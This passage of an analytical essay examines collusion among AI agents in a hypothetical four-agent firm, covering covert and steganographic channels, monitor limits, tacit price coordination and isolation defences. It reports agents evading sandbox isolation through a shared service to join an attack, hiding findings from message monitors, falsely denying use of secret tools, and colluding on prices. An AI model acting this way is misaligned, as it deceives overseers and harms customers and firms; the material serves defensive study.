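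### Measures that help one goal and harm the other

Some protections against outsiders make collusion easier to carry out or harder to detect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call such conflicts between security requirements "security-security trade-offs".

An orchestrator gives the firm one place to filter messages, check permissions and keep records. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on arranging agents in a tree. But an orchestrator is also a single point of failure, and one that goes wrong can reach every agent below it. The firm could instead use an ordinary program with fixed routes, which has no aims of its own but can't work out how to divide a job that nobody foresaw.

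Encryption has a similar drawback. If only the receiving agent can decrypt a message, an intruder on the network can't read it, but neither can the firm's monitor. The firm can decrypt all messages at a gateway it controls, though an attacker who takes over the gateway can then read them too.

Cryptographic identities let an agent verify who sent a message, which keeps out impostors. But colluding agents could use the same identities to authenticate messages hidden inside ordinary text. If an overseer then posed as a conspirator to see which agents would join in, it would fail the identity check. Withholding identities would not solve the problem, because researchers have found a way for agents to covertly agree on secret keys without them. The agents at Hugging Face used names they had made up instead. Although identities don't protect against collusion, they still seem worth having because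 they leave a record of which agent did what.

Agents may also favour others that they believe belong to their own model family. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator gave the whole implementation job to an agent from its own family, although the other available agent had supplied better evidence about safety. In another run, an orchestrator running on Minimax-M3 let a mislabelled agent inspect and install an add-on without any independent check. The agent appeared to be from the orchestrator's family but was really GPT-5.6-Luna. Verified identities would have prevented this mix-up, but they would also let an orchestrator that prefers its own family favour it more reliably. Two runs are too few to show how common this preference is.

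Using one model for every agent simplifies security review, because the firm has only one set of weaknesses to test for. But similar agents may make the same choices without communicating with one another. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model. That figure alone does not show that similarity caused the cooperation, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI had launched on each model.

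There is better evidence of problems when a model reviews agents running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5%, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One analysis agent failed to make clear that a code change with an innocent description was malicious. When the investigators asked another to review the incident again, it suggested that the first account might have overstated its seriousness, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign of deliberate deception, but couldn't rule it out.

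Mixing models brings a different danger, because a harmful job can be split so that a capable model does the hard parts and an unguarded one does the parts the capable model would refuse. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. Together the two produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either alone. Both models are now old, but harmful jobs can still be split this way.

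Warnings between agents can help defend against an outside attack, but they require the agents to write to one another freely, which a safeguard against harmful coordination would restrict. Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents, in which spreading malicious instructions could cause an explosion. When they gave the agents a false memory of having once refused such an instruction, the share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. When the memory also included warning the other agents, the share rose to 90.0%.

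### Insider threats and the worst case

A security engineer might reply that none of this is new. Organisations have long planned for insider threats, meaning harm from people who already have legitimate access. Engineers also plan for the worst case when an attacker controls several machines, assuming that all of them collude under a single powerful adversary. A firm that treated its agents this way would plan for collusion even if it worried only about hackers.

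This works as a method. The firm assumes that a set of agents, *C*, is compromised and asks what they could do together. The answer is the same whether an attacker coordinates them or they coordinate themselves. If *C* contains the coding agent and the payments agent, the firm should find that together they can raise the payment limit. It can then move the limit to a place where the coding agent can't edit it, which stops both outside attackers and colluding agents from raising it this way.

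The usual protections against insiders are weaker for agents. Separation of duties requires one person to order a payment and another to approve it, on the assumption that the second will probably not go along with a fraud. That is a poor assumption for two copies of one model. Computer scientists also have methods for reaching reliable agreement when some machines in a group are faulty or hostile, but the classic version, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed in 1982, works only if fewer than a third of the machines are. Of the 533 agents that had been on the Hugging Face message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. These agents had already chosen to take part in the board, so the share among all of OpenAI's test agents was far lower, but a defence that relied on most of the agents in this group being honest would have failed.

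The larger difficulty is deciding which agents belong in *C*. A firm that fears outsiders will include the agents that outsiders can reach. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that insider threats can emerge among agents without infiltration, and that in large systems it may be unclear which agents are insiders. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, likewise find that existing security frameworks do not adequately cover emergent collusion. The firm could put every agent in *C* permanently, but then no agent could rely on what another told it, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of having several agents.

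Self-copying injections give the firm a selfish reason to come close to this. If one infected email can reach all four agents, then all four belong in *C*, including the orchestrator. This reason weakens as the firm's defences improve. Once filters and labels keep outside text away from the coding agent and the payments agent, outsiders can't easily hijack them. A firm concerned only with hijacking can then sensibly take both out of *C*, even though they are the two agents that made the deal over the payment limit.

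## Communication channels that remain between isolated agents

Suppose the firm cuts the link between the coding agent and the payments agent. By premise 3, harmful coordination needs a link, so this should prevent their deal over the payment limit. The cut is worth making only if agents with a private link would sometimes use it for harm and agents without one can't easily find another. Researchers have mainly used games and simulated workplaces to study what agents do with a private link. The question of whether anyone can fully separate two programs on shared machines dates from the 1970s.

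### A private channel between two colleagues

Nakamura and colleagues ran their tests in three simulated workplaces. In the first, agents playing software engineers divide up tickets. In the second, agents running hospital departments schedule patients while another agent moves supplies. In the third, assistants arrange meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then commit to their choices. To test for unprompted collusion, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them an extra channel that the others couldn't read. They presented it in the prompt just like the public channel, with no hint of collusion.

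Their definition, a loss of at least Δ on the group's objective, measures the damage. To describe the pull towards it, they treat each agent as if it maximised

(1 − λ)·F(x) + λ·G(x),

where F is the group's objective and G is a private objective of the coalition. An ordinary cooperative prompt sets λ to zero. Collusion is unprompted if the agents behave as though λ were above zero anyway.

Nobody can read λ off a model, so the researchers looked for signs of it in what the agents wrote and in what they did. Another model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. For the actions, they computed each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Then

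coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If this is positive, the pair came closer to their best options than their colleagues did.

Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models when two agents got a private channel. Any rise counted, however small, so about half the models would have shown one even if the channel had made no difference. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Ratings of the messages rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average, though only two models gained a full point. The private channel changed how the agents talked to each other, but there was no dependable change in what they did. Nakamura and colleagues describe unprompted collusion as happening mainly in messages.

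The one partial exception was GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers reran it with 50 random set-ups instead of 10, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model because it already showed a large effect, so the result is at best a hint. When they compared models by size, the larger ones showed less of this behaviour in their actions.

When the pair were prompted to maximise their own joint reward, message ratings rose by at least a point in 15 of the 19 models, and coalition advantage also rose in 15. Even then, some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions. The damage a coalition could do depended heavily on its members' powers. In the hospital, saboteurs who included the supplies agent raised the group's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with less than 0.1 in normal operation. Coalitions of department agents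 did less harm because they had fewer ways to do it. In the four-agent firm, the payments agent most needs monitoring.

The study also gives a reason not to cut links indiscriminately. In networks where any two agents were at most two steps apart, agents often rejected colluders' false claims about who was free for a meeting, because they could check with a neighbour. Isolating every agent from every other also takes this check away from the honest ones. Auditing the private channel and verifying claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly while leaving the links in place.

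These tests gave the two agents secrecy and extra room to talk at the same time, so the researchers can't separate the two effects. Some of what the rating model marked as collusion may just be ordinary planning that the extra room allowed.

### Players who are offered a secret ally

That study gave agents a private channel without asking them, whereas *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) lets agents choose whether to use a secret tool. Four agents play a game, and one of them is offered a tool to share with a partner. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. One tool is a private message channel, and the other is a stream of strategic hints that the other players don't get. The standard offer openly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the others.

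The researchers used two games. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players lay cards face down, may lie about them, and risk elimination if someone challenges a lie. In Cleanup, players share an orchard where apples grow only while somebody keeps the river clean, and they can freeze one another for a few turns.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time, even though the offer called them unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the eight larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, but three of the four small ones still accepted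 more than half of the offers.

Newer models show the same dependence on wording. The researchers made 50 offers of each kind to four of them in Liar's Bar:

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

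Claude Opus 5 always took the openly unfair channel but never the openly unfair hints, so the results in this table don't seem to follow a stable principle.

GPT-4.1 accepted the channel every time it was offered, but only 30% of its attempted alliances formed, because it usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. A firm that runs different models might get some protection from such mismatches, though a differently worded invitation could remove it.

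Zeng and Rudzicz tested four small open models and found that alliances worked where they formed. In Liar's Bar, the allies challenged other players' claims in 30.7% of cases, down from 97.6% without the private channel, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. They sent 1,869 private messages, sharing their hands in about 80% of them and promising not to challenge each other in 74%. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring.

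The researchers also checked whether agents would admit accepting a tool. For each recorded acceptance, they told the agent that an observer would either check the record or see only its public report, then asked whether it had accepted. In 456 reports about secret tools, agents falsely answered no 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they had kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the report. Under that condition, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool and Claude Opus 5 never did. A firm that wants to know which of its agents have been communicating should therefore keep its own logs rather than rely on the agents' reports.

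### What games can show about a firm's agents

Neither study shows how often a firm's agents would collude. Bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, so an agent that takes a secret ally may just be trying to win. A firm tells its payments agent to pay bills and does not reward it for beating the coding agent. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the openly unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. But the eight open models accepted them as often as before, so the instruction explains only part of the behaviour.

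The neutral offers are probably closer to what a firm's agents would encounter, since firms don't label their internal chat channels unfair. But most deployers would want an agent to accept a messaging tool from someone in charge, so acceptance alone is weak evidence of anything bad. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models simply accept any tool they are offered. Under the same neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted the secret ones.

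Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral channel when the prompt mentioned no observer, and never did when it mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see the decision. Nakamura and colleagues chose realistic, interactive tasks to make models less likely to suspect a test, but did not measure whether they did.

So these rates should not be assumed to apply to a firm. But I think most readers will accept the more modest claims that current models can use a private channel against others when they have something to gain, and that a model's refusal when the situation is described one way doesn't reliably predict a refusal when it is described another way. That is enough to make the channel worth removing if the firm can do so.

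### Why shared resources leak

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a running program from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it. The worry came from shared computers, where a customer gives private data to someone else's program, which might pass the data on to the program's owner.

Lampson's examples fall into three groups. The program may write to storage that another program can read. It may use a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Or it may use a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

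All three exist in the four-agent firm. The coding agent and the payments agent may both have access to a code repository, which is storage. The coding agent's use of computing capacity changes the amount on the provider's bill, which the payments agent reads in order to pay it. If both agents run on the same machine, heavy work by one may slow the other. The firm built none of these as a link between agents, and a matrix of permitted messages would not list them.

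The general argument is short. Suppose agent A can put some shared thing into any of k states that agent B can tell apart. Each time A does so, B can learn up to

log₂ k bits

about what A knows. This is zero only if k = 1, which means that B can't notice anything A does to the shared thing. For practical purposes, B then isn't sharing it. A firm can remove a particular channel by giving each agent its own copy of the resource, but efficiency is usually why the agents shared it in the first place.

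A firm could try to list and block every such channel. Lampson thought their number large but finite, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Engineers soon concluded that they could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on performance, but that hiding differences in timing would slow the machine unreasonably.

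Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, the standard that Garby and colleagues later adapted to AI agents. As SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of actions in the system. A does not interfere with B if

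out_B(*w*) = out_B(*w* without A's actions) for every *w*,

where out_B is everything B sees. An engineer who can prove this has no need to list channels, because the condition excludes every channel that shows up in B's outputs, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof covers only what the engineer included in out_B, however. If the model of the system has no clock in it, the proof does not exclude leaks through timing.

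The larger problem is that the firm doesn't want noninterference between most of its agents, because their jobs are connected. For example, the coding agent maintains the script that the payments agent uses to send money. If the coding agent's actions were deleted from the record, the payments agent would be running last year's script and would see something different, so the two agents interfere. Later versions of the theory allow one agent to influence another only through a named intermediary. This fits a firm that sends everything through an orchestrator or a filter, but security then depends on what the intermediary lets through.

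### How much a permitted message can hide

Even a message that the firm reads and approves can carry more than its plain meaning, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose that at each token the writer has on average 2^h equally acceptable ways to continue. A message of n tokens then has about 2^(nh) acceptable versions, and the choice among them can carry up to

n × h bits.

A message of 500 tokens with one spare bit per token can hide up to 500 bits, enough for about 60 characters of ordinary typed text. An amount of money up to €100,000 needs only 17 bits. One spare bit per token is a cautious figure, since Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, estimates that typical messages between agents have several. The usable capacity would still be lower than 500 bits, because the two agents would have to share a way of reading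 the hidden part and the sender would have to keep the text looking natural, and both use up much of the capacity.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, first studied this danger systematically in large language models. They also explained why agents might hide their collusion without any special wish to deceive. Let an agent's total reward be

J = g + r,

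where g rewards it for its task and r for keeping to the rules. If two agents do their tasks better by colluding, g goes up. If an overseer catches them, r goes down. Collusion that the overseer can't see raises g and leaves r unchanged, so it gives a higher J than honest work. Open collusion gives a lower J than honest work if the penalty is larger than the gain. An overseer who punishes only what it can see therefore makes hidden collusion the best-paid choice.

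GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors at hiding information in messages, but Motwani and colleagues still judged the abilities of models at the time to be limited, and warned that these abilities were growing fast. They considered having another model rewrite every message, which should destroy information hidden in the exact wording. But the rewrite has to keep the meaning, so information hidden in the choice of what to say can survive. Rewriting also often made the agents worse at their tasks.

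The warning now looks justified. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that two of five sender models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reliably passed confidential findings to a partner, although their instructions forbade it and a monitor checked every message. The partner identified the right finding 99% of the time with Sol and 96% with Terra, compared with 25% by guessing. The other three models did much worse, and the monitor rejected most of what Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. The experiment rewarded both agents when the partner got the answer right, which is the kind of incentive that Motwani and colleagues had described.

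One of its results was that the partner did no better than chance without a record of the pair's earlier exchanges. Clearing agents' memory between sessions, as some sandboxes do, may therefore prevent two agents from building up a private understanding over weeks. It would not help within one long session, and it would be a drawback for a firm that wants its agents to learn from experience.

A monitor that reads messages has a further handicap. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) examines what a passive monitor can conclude when it does not know how the sender turns its private information into messages. Write s for the private information and z for the message. The monitor sees how often each message occurs,

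P(z) = Σ P(s)·Q(z | s), summed over all s,

but it can't see Q, the rule that connects the two. Different rules can produce the same P(z). In one of them the message may depend on the secret, and in another not at all. A log in which every message looks normal, in normal proportions, is therefore no proof that nothing leaked. The firm would learn more by testing the agent with different secrets and comparing what it writes, which requires control over the agent's inputs as well as a copy of its outputs.

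### The message board at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 test agents got around OpenAI's isolation through a shared internal service. Wijk and colleagues focused on one week of the incident. They estimate that their records contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and they know that the agents also communicated elsewhere. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

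The agents had separate sandboxes but shared a service that had an ordinary function and wasn't designed to keep its users apart. It served as a storage channel of the kind Lampson described half a century earlier, at a company with far more security expertise than most deployers have. The case is also evidence that isolation aimed at one danger doesn't automatically cover another. Developers isolate test agents mainly to keep them away from the outside world and to make each result independent. A service inside the boundary can look harmless for both purposes if nobody expects the agents to try to contact each other.

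It is much less clear how much of this applies to commercial deployments, and several conditions of the test made coordination more likely. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so there were many chances for one to notice another. Many had impossible tasks and the same reason to cheat. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. One researcher told Wijk's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they so readily accepted requests from unfamiliar agents.

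A firm with four agents on different jobs has much less of this, or none. But its agents may run for months with shared storage, tickets and chat, and with fewer people watching. Several OpenAI researchers also said that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues point to similar reports about other companies' agents, so the July board was not an isolated event. The investigation gives no rate for ordinary business use, and we can't use 1,200 out of tens of thousands as one, because we don't know how many of the others ever had a reason to look for help.

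The incident gives evidence both for and against premise 3. The agents needed a channel to work together, and Wijk and colleagues doubt that any of them could have achieved the same things alone, even with much more time, so removing the channel would have prevented a great deal. But OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated these agents, and other deployers may make the same mistake.

### Narrower messages

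A firm that can't close every channel can still limit how much information the remaining ones carry. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, states that covert channels cannot be eliminated and aims to reduce them to a rate that is hard to exploit. In sensitive settings, agents must fill in fixed forms with options from a list instead of writing free text. The system also sends outside requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes and limits how much an agent may send.

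Fixed forms leave much less room for hidden messages than free text does. If a form allows M different messages, each one carries at most log₂ M bits. Suppose the payments agent may answer the orchestrator only with one of four statuses, for a task whose number the orchestrator has already set. Each answer then carries at most two bits, so fifty answers a day carry at most 100 bits, or about a dozen characters. Fifty free-text messages of 500 tokens, with one spare bit per token, could hide 25,000 bits a day, or about a page of text.

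The payments agent cannot safely use the full two bits for hidden messages if the orchestrator can check with the bank whether a payment went through. The agent then has to report the true status or risk discovery, which leaves it little or no choice. Free text always leaves more room for hidden messages, because even a true report can be worded in thousands of acceptable ways.

Like the narrow message filters that stop planted payment orders, such forms help prevent both hijacking and harmful coordination but reduce flexibility. The firm has to apply them to shared files and tickets as well as to messages.

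How small a channel must be to prevent harmful coordination depends on what the agents still have to tell each other. To work out the deal over the payment limit from scratch, they need to exchange an offer, a counter-offer and some assurance that each side will deliver, which is very slow at 100 bits a day. If both agents already understand the deal, they need only one bit to agree to it.

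## Coordination without messages

Two agents that already understand a deal may not need to exchange any messages. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can both keep their prices high because each can read the other's sign. According to premise 3, harmful coordination needs links between agents. But if agents can also coordinate by watching the same public events, or act together because they are alike, a firm can cut every link and still not prevent harmful coordination.

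### Why agents act alike

In tacit coordination, agents act together without exchanging messages, because each takes account of what the others do or will probably do. Harmful tacit coordination is also collusion if the agents do it knowingly. Economists use "collusion" more loosely, for prices that stay above the competitive level, whether or not the pricing programs coordinate knowingly.

Agents can also act alike without coordinating. Copies of one model share their training, which may lead each to the same choice whatever the others do. Some agreement is coincidence. If two agents each independently answer yes a third of the time and no otherwise, they give the same answer in 5/9 of cases (1/9 both yes, 4/9 both no).

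Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated these explanations by changing the reward. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name, for example, any city or any colour. Some had only to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some earned one for differing. The share of pairs that gave the same answer was:

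| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The first version did not reward agreement, so most of the 58% probably comes from shared training. The rise to 72% and the fall to 27% show that the models also adjusted to a partner's likely answer. But copies still agreed more than a quarter of the time when agreeing meant losing the reward, so an incentive to differ does not fully overcome a shared tendency. These models are all at least a year old.

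### Prices that stay high without an agreement

In the classic experiment, published in 2020, Calvano and three co-authors let programs that learn by trial and error set prices in a simulated market, with no way to send messages. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price. Some economists doubt that this was coordination, because a program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a price cut would be profitable. The programs also needed long training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

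Language models can coordinate on prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language model set prices for each of two competing firms, with plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents were shown each other's past prices but were not told that their rival was a program. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the focus on long-run profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could sell more.

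To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The agent then set higher prices. Reasoning about a rival's reaction was therefore part of why it raised prices, which makes this tacit coordination and not just a shared habit. They report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

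Lee extended the experiment to four firms, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each mix of models. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Firms that each responded as well as they could to the others in a single period would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each, while a cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. The temptation to cheat was large, since one firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others held at 2.05 would earn 0.34. Lee measured

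collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.79, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.72, and four of a DeepSeek model averaged 0.24. Copies of GPT-5 Nano averaged −0.15 because their prices drifted above even the cartel price, not because they competed. Customers paid more and the firms gained nothing. These are cheap models with reasoning set to the minimum, and stronger ones may behave differently.

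Both explanations for acting alike appear in these markets. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50 before seeing a rival's price, so the identical openings can only come from what the copies had in common. The later moves were partly responses to rivals. Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

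Agents can also divide a market between them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that chose how much of each of two goods to produce, without exchanging messages and with profit as their only aim. In half of 90 runs, the firms reached the most severe of five grades of market division, in which each firm largely leaves one good to the other. The grades compare the result with what the firms would do if each only responded to the other's output.

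This is weaker evidence of harm to customers than the pricing experiments, because the grades measure which agent makes what, not whether total output fell. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found the same division earlier. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in that study often produced more than a monopolist would.

### Two payments agents and one supplier

Suppose the four-agent firm and an unrelated firm run their payments agents on the same model. Each firm owes the same supplier €40,000, due within thirty days. A credit-rating service that both firms use then downgrades the supplier. Each agent decides to hold its payment until the last day, in case the supplier fails before it delivers. The supplier could survive one delayed payment but not two, so it closes.

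Let *q* be the probability that each agent holds its payment after such a downgrade, and ρ the correlation between their choices. The probability that both hold is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If each agent holds with probability *q* = 1/3, both hold in 11% of cases when they choose independently and in 33% when they always choose alike. Either way, each firm sees its own agent hold a third of the time, so neither can detect the difference from its own records.

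Correlations this strong do occur. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four separate calls to one model decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if a third took part. When each prompt contained a different random identifier, the groups did about as well as independent random choices would have. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 91% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 88%, compared with 19% and 22% for independent choices.

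The models behaved as though they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. Acting in unison more than tripled the group's losses, so they were not coordinating in any useful sense. The effect also depended on wording. When the prompt presented the string as a record's identifier instead of the agent's own, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 59% of the time.

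A credit rating could make two agents' decisions correlate at least as strongly as the identifier did, because the rating is relevant to the decision to pay and the identifier was not. However, the four prompts in the shared-identifier groups were identical, while two firms would give their agents different instructions and records. Those differences should weaken the correlation, but the experiment does not show by how much.

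The firm's isolation measures all work as intended here, and the supplier still closes:

| Measure | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Sandbox and closed network | Block connections between the two agents, which have none |
| Communication matrix and message filters | Find no message to refuse |
| Capability labels | Show, correctly, that the rating came from a trusted service |
| Least privilege | Limits the payments an agent can make, but waiting within the agreed thirty days needs no permission |
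| Human approval of payments | Applies only once an agent proposes a payment |

Cutting off the rating service would help, but the firm subscribes to it so that its agent will react to its ratings. If the agents had read about the supplier on an ordinary news site, strict labels could make things worse, because an agent that has read untrusted text cannot pay anyone without approval. Both payments would wait until an employee dealt with them.

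### Plans that need a division of labour

A defender of premise 3 can reply that prices and payment dates are simple choices. In a long scheme, agents need to take different roles and adjust when something goes wrong, and they have to exchange messages to do that.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 small models in one-off games without messages. Each copy was told that the other players ran the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the worst result the players could reach in a symmetric equilibrium, where all follow the same strategy and none gains by changing it alone. Many models did well when the copies had to choose the same option, but several open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, when they had to choose different ones, because identical reasoning led both copies to the same option.

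GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two stronger models in the test, scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices. In teams with three options, nearly all the open models scored below zero in most games. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show how well strong models coordinate in larger groups.

Agents also find it harder to recover from mistakes without messages. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two silent agents that cooperated until one stopped in round 6 to test the other. Each then retaliated just as the other returned to cooperation, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating for the rest of the game. In another pair, which could exchange messages, cooperation broke down in rounds 16 and 17 but resumed in round 18.

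Agents can sometimes infer their roles from the situation. In the market-division study of 2024, each firm took over the good it could make more cheaply. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the members of a group from 1 to 4, GPT-6 Sol's agents 1 and 3 nearly always took part, agent 2 almost never did, and agent 4 did so about a third of the time. A company's agents have different names, jobs and permissions, so they have more information than a number from which to infer their roles. However, dividing two goods is much simpler than coordinating a plan with many steps.

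A bigger weakness of the reply is that agents can coordinate silently to find a channel and then talk. Tan, Olhava and colleagues tested this in *More than Independent* (2026) with copies of one model taking the same quiz. For each question, half the copies had the answer in their private notes. All could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

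Tan and colleagues counted how often a copy that lacked an answer took it from another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this rose from 17% of chances with 2 copies to 56% with 128. If each copy that has the answer has probability π of posting it under the title that a searching copy tries, then with *h* such copies the probability that at least one has done so is

1 − (1 − π)^*h*.

If π is 20%, the chance is 20% with one copy and 83% with eight. In the largest groups, most models did better than this reasoning predicts, partly because copies that saw others' notes became more likely to post their own.

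An agent that has found the page can leave requests and assignments there, so the agents no longer have to divide the work without communicating. OpenAI's agents may have come together on the German wiki in this way, though nobody has established how they did. Isolation helps at this step, because copies that guess the same title will find nothing if there is no place where both can write. Premise 3 therefore holds up fairly well for long plans, provided the firm closes the shared places as well as the links it built itself.

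### What would help, and who would pay for it

Using different models makes accidental matches rarer. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time, two copies of Gemma 3 27B 64%, and one of each only 5.4%. Two random members of a half-and-half group therefore match

¼ × 30% + ¼ × 64% + ½ × 5.4% ≈ 26%

of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the two unmixed groups. The benefit shrinks as the group grows, since one match is enough to pass on an answer. Mixed groups of four shared answers 15 percentage points less often than the average of the unmixed groups, but mixed groups of sixteen only 6 points less often.

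Mixing models does less to prevent coordination in markets, probably because a firm can see a rival's price and respond to it whichever model set it. In Lee's experiment, only the market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the unmixed ones, at 0.02 against an average of 0.40. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, higher than with either model alone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs divided the market about as much as matched ones. Models from different suppliers can also behave alike. GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models that Ezaki and colleagues tested gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90% of the time.

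A security team that prefers a single model because it is easier to review would have to give up using just one. In the supplier case, the team could not tell whether the change had helped, because it does not know which model the other firm uses.

Random numbers are an easier remedy when agents act alike because they share the same tendencies. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving each agent a private random number made their choices nearly independent. When agents were only told to choose independently, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's shared-identifier groups were still unanimous. Each firm could use ordinary software to pick a random payment date within the thirty days.

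Security teams have a reason to use random draws in audits. Ezaki and colleagues told GPT-6 Sol to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. Out of 1,008 requests it picked 17, all among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the range. Anyone able to choose an identifier could have avoided review. When each request came with a random number, all four models tested followed it almost without exception. But a team that fixes its audits this way has no security reason to supply random numbers for choosing payment dates too.

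Random draws do nothing about high prices, which firms keep up because they pay. There the incentive has to change. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried a written ban on collusion, and severe market division fell only from 50% of runs to 44%. They then had a program watch both firms' output for signs of division, warn them, and take from 35% to 100% of a round's profit in fines. Severe division fell to 5.6%. By their reasoning, such a scheme deters firms if

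probability of detection × expected penalty ≥ extra profit from dividing the market.

The program imposed 427 fines over 90 runs, so the threat of a fine was often not enough to deter the agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game the program's fixed thresholds.

Whoever runs such a scheme has to see what all the firms do together and have the power to fine them. A competition authority can have both, but one firm's security team has neither. In its logs, the team would see an agent that set prices within its permissions and sent no suspicious messages. The firm also earns more while prices stay high, so the team would be spending its budget to reduce the firm's profit. The supplier's failure does hurt the two firms that depended on it, but that gives their purchasing departments a reason to pay suppliers earlier rather than giving their security teams a reason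 to buy a second model.

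## The cost of isolation and the harm that falls on others

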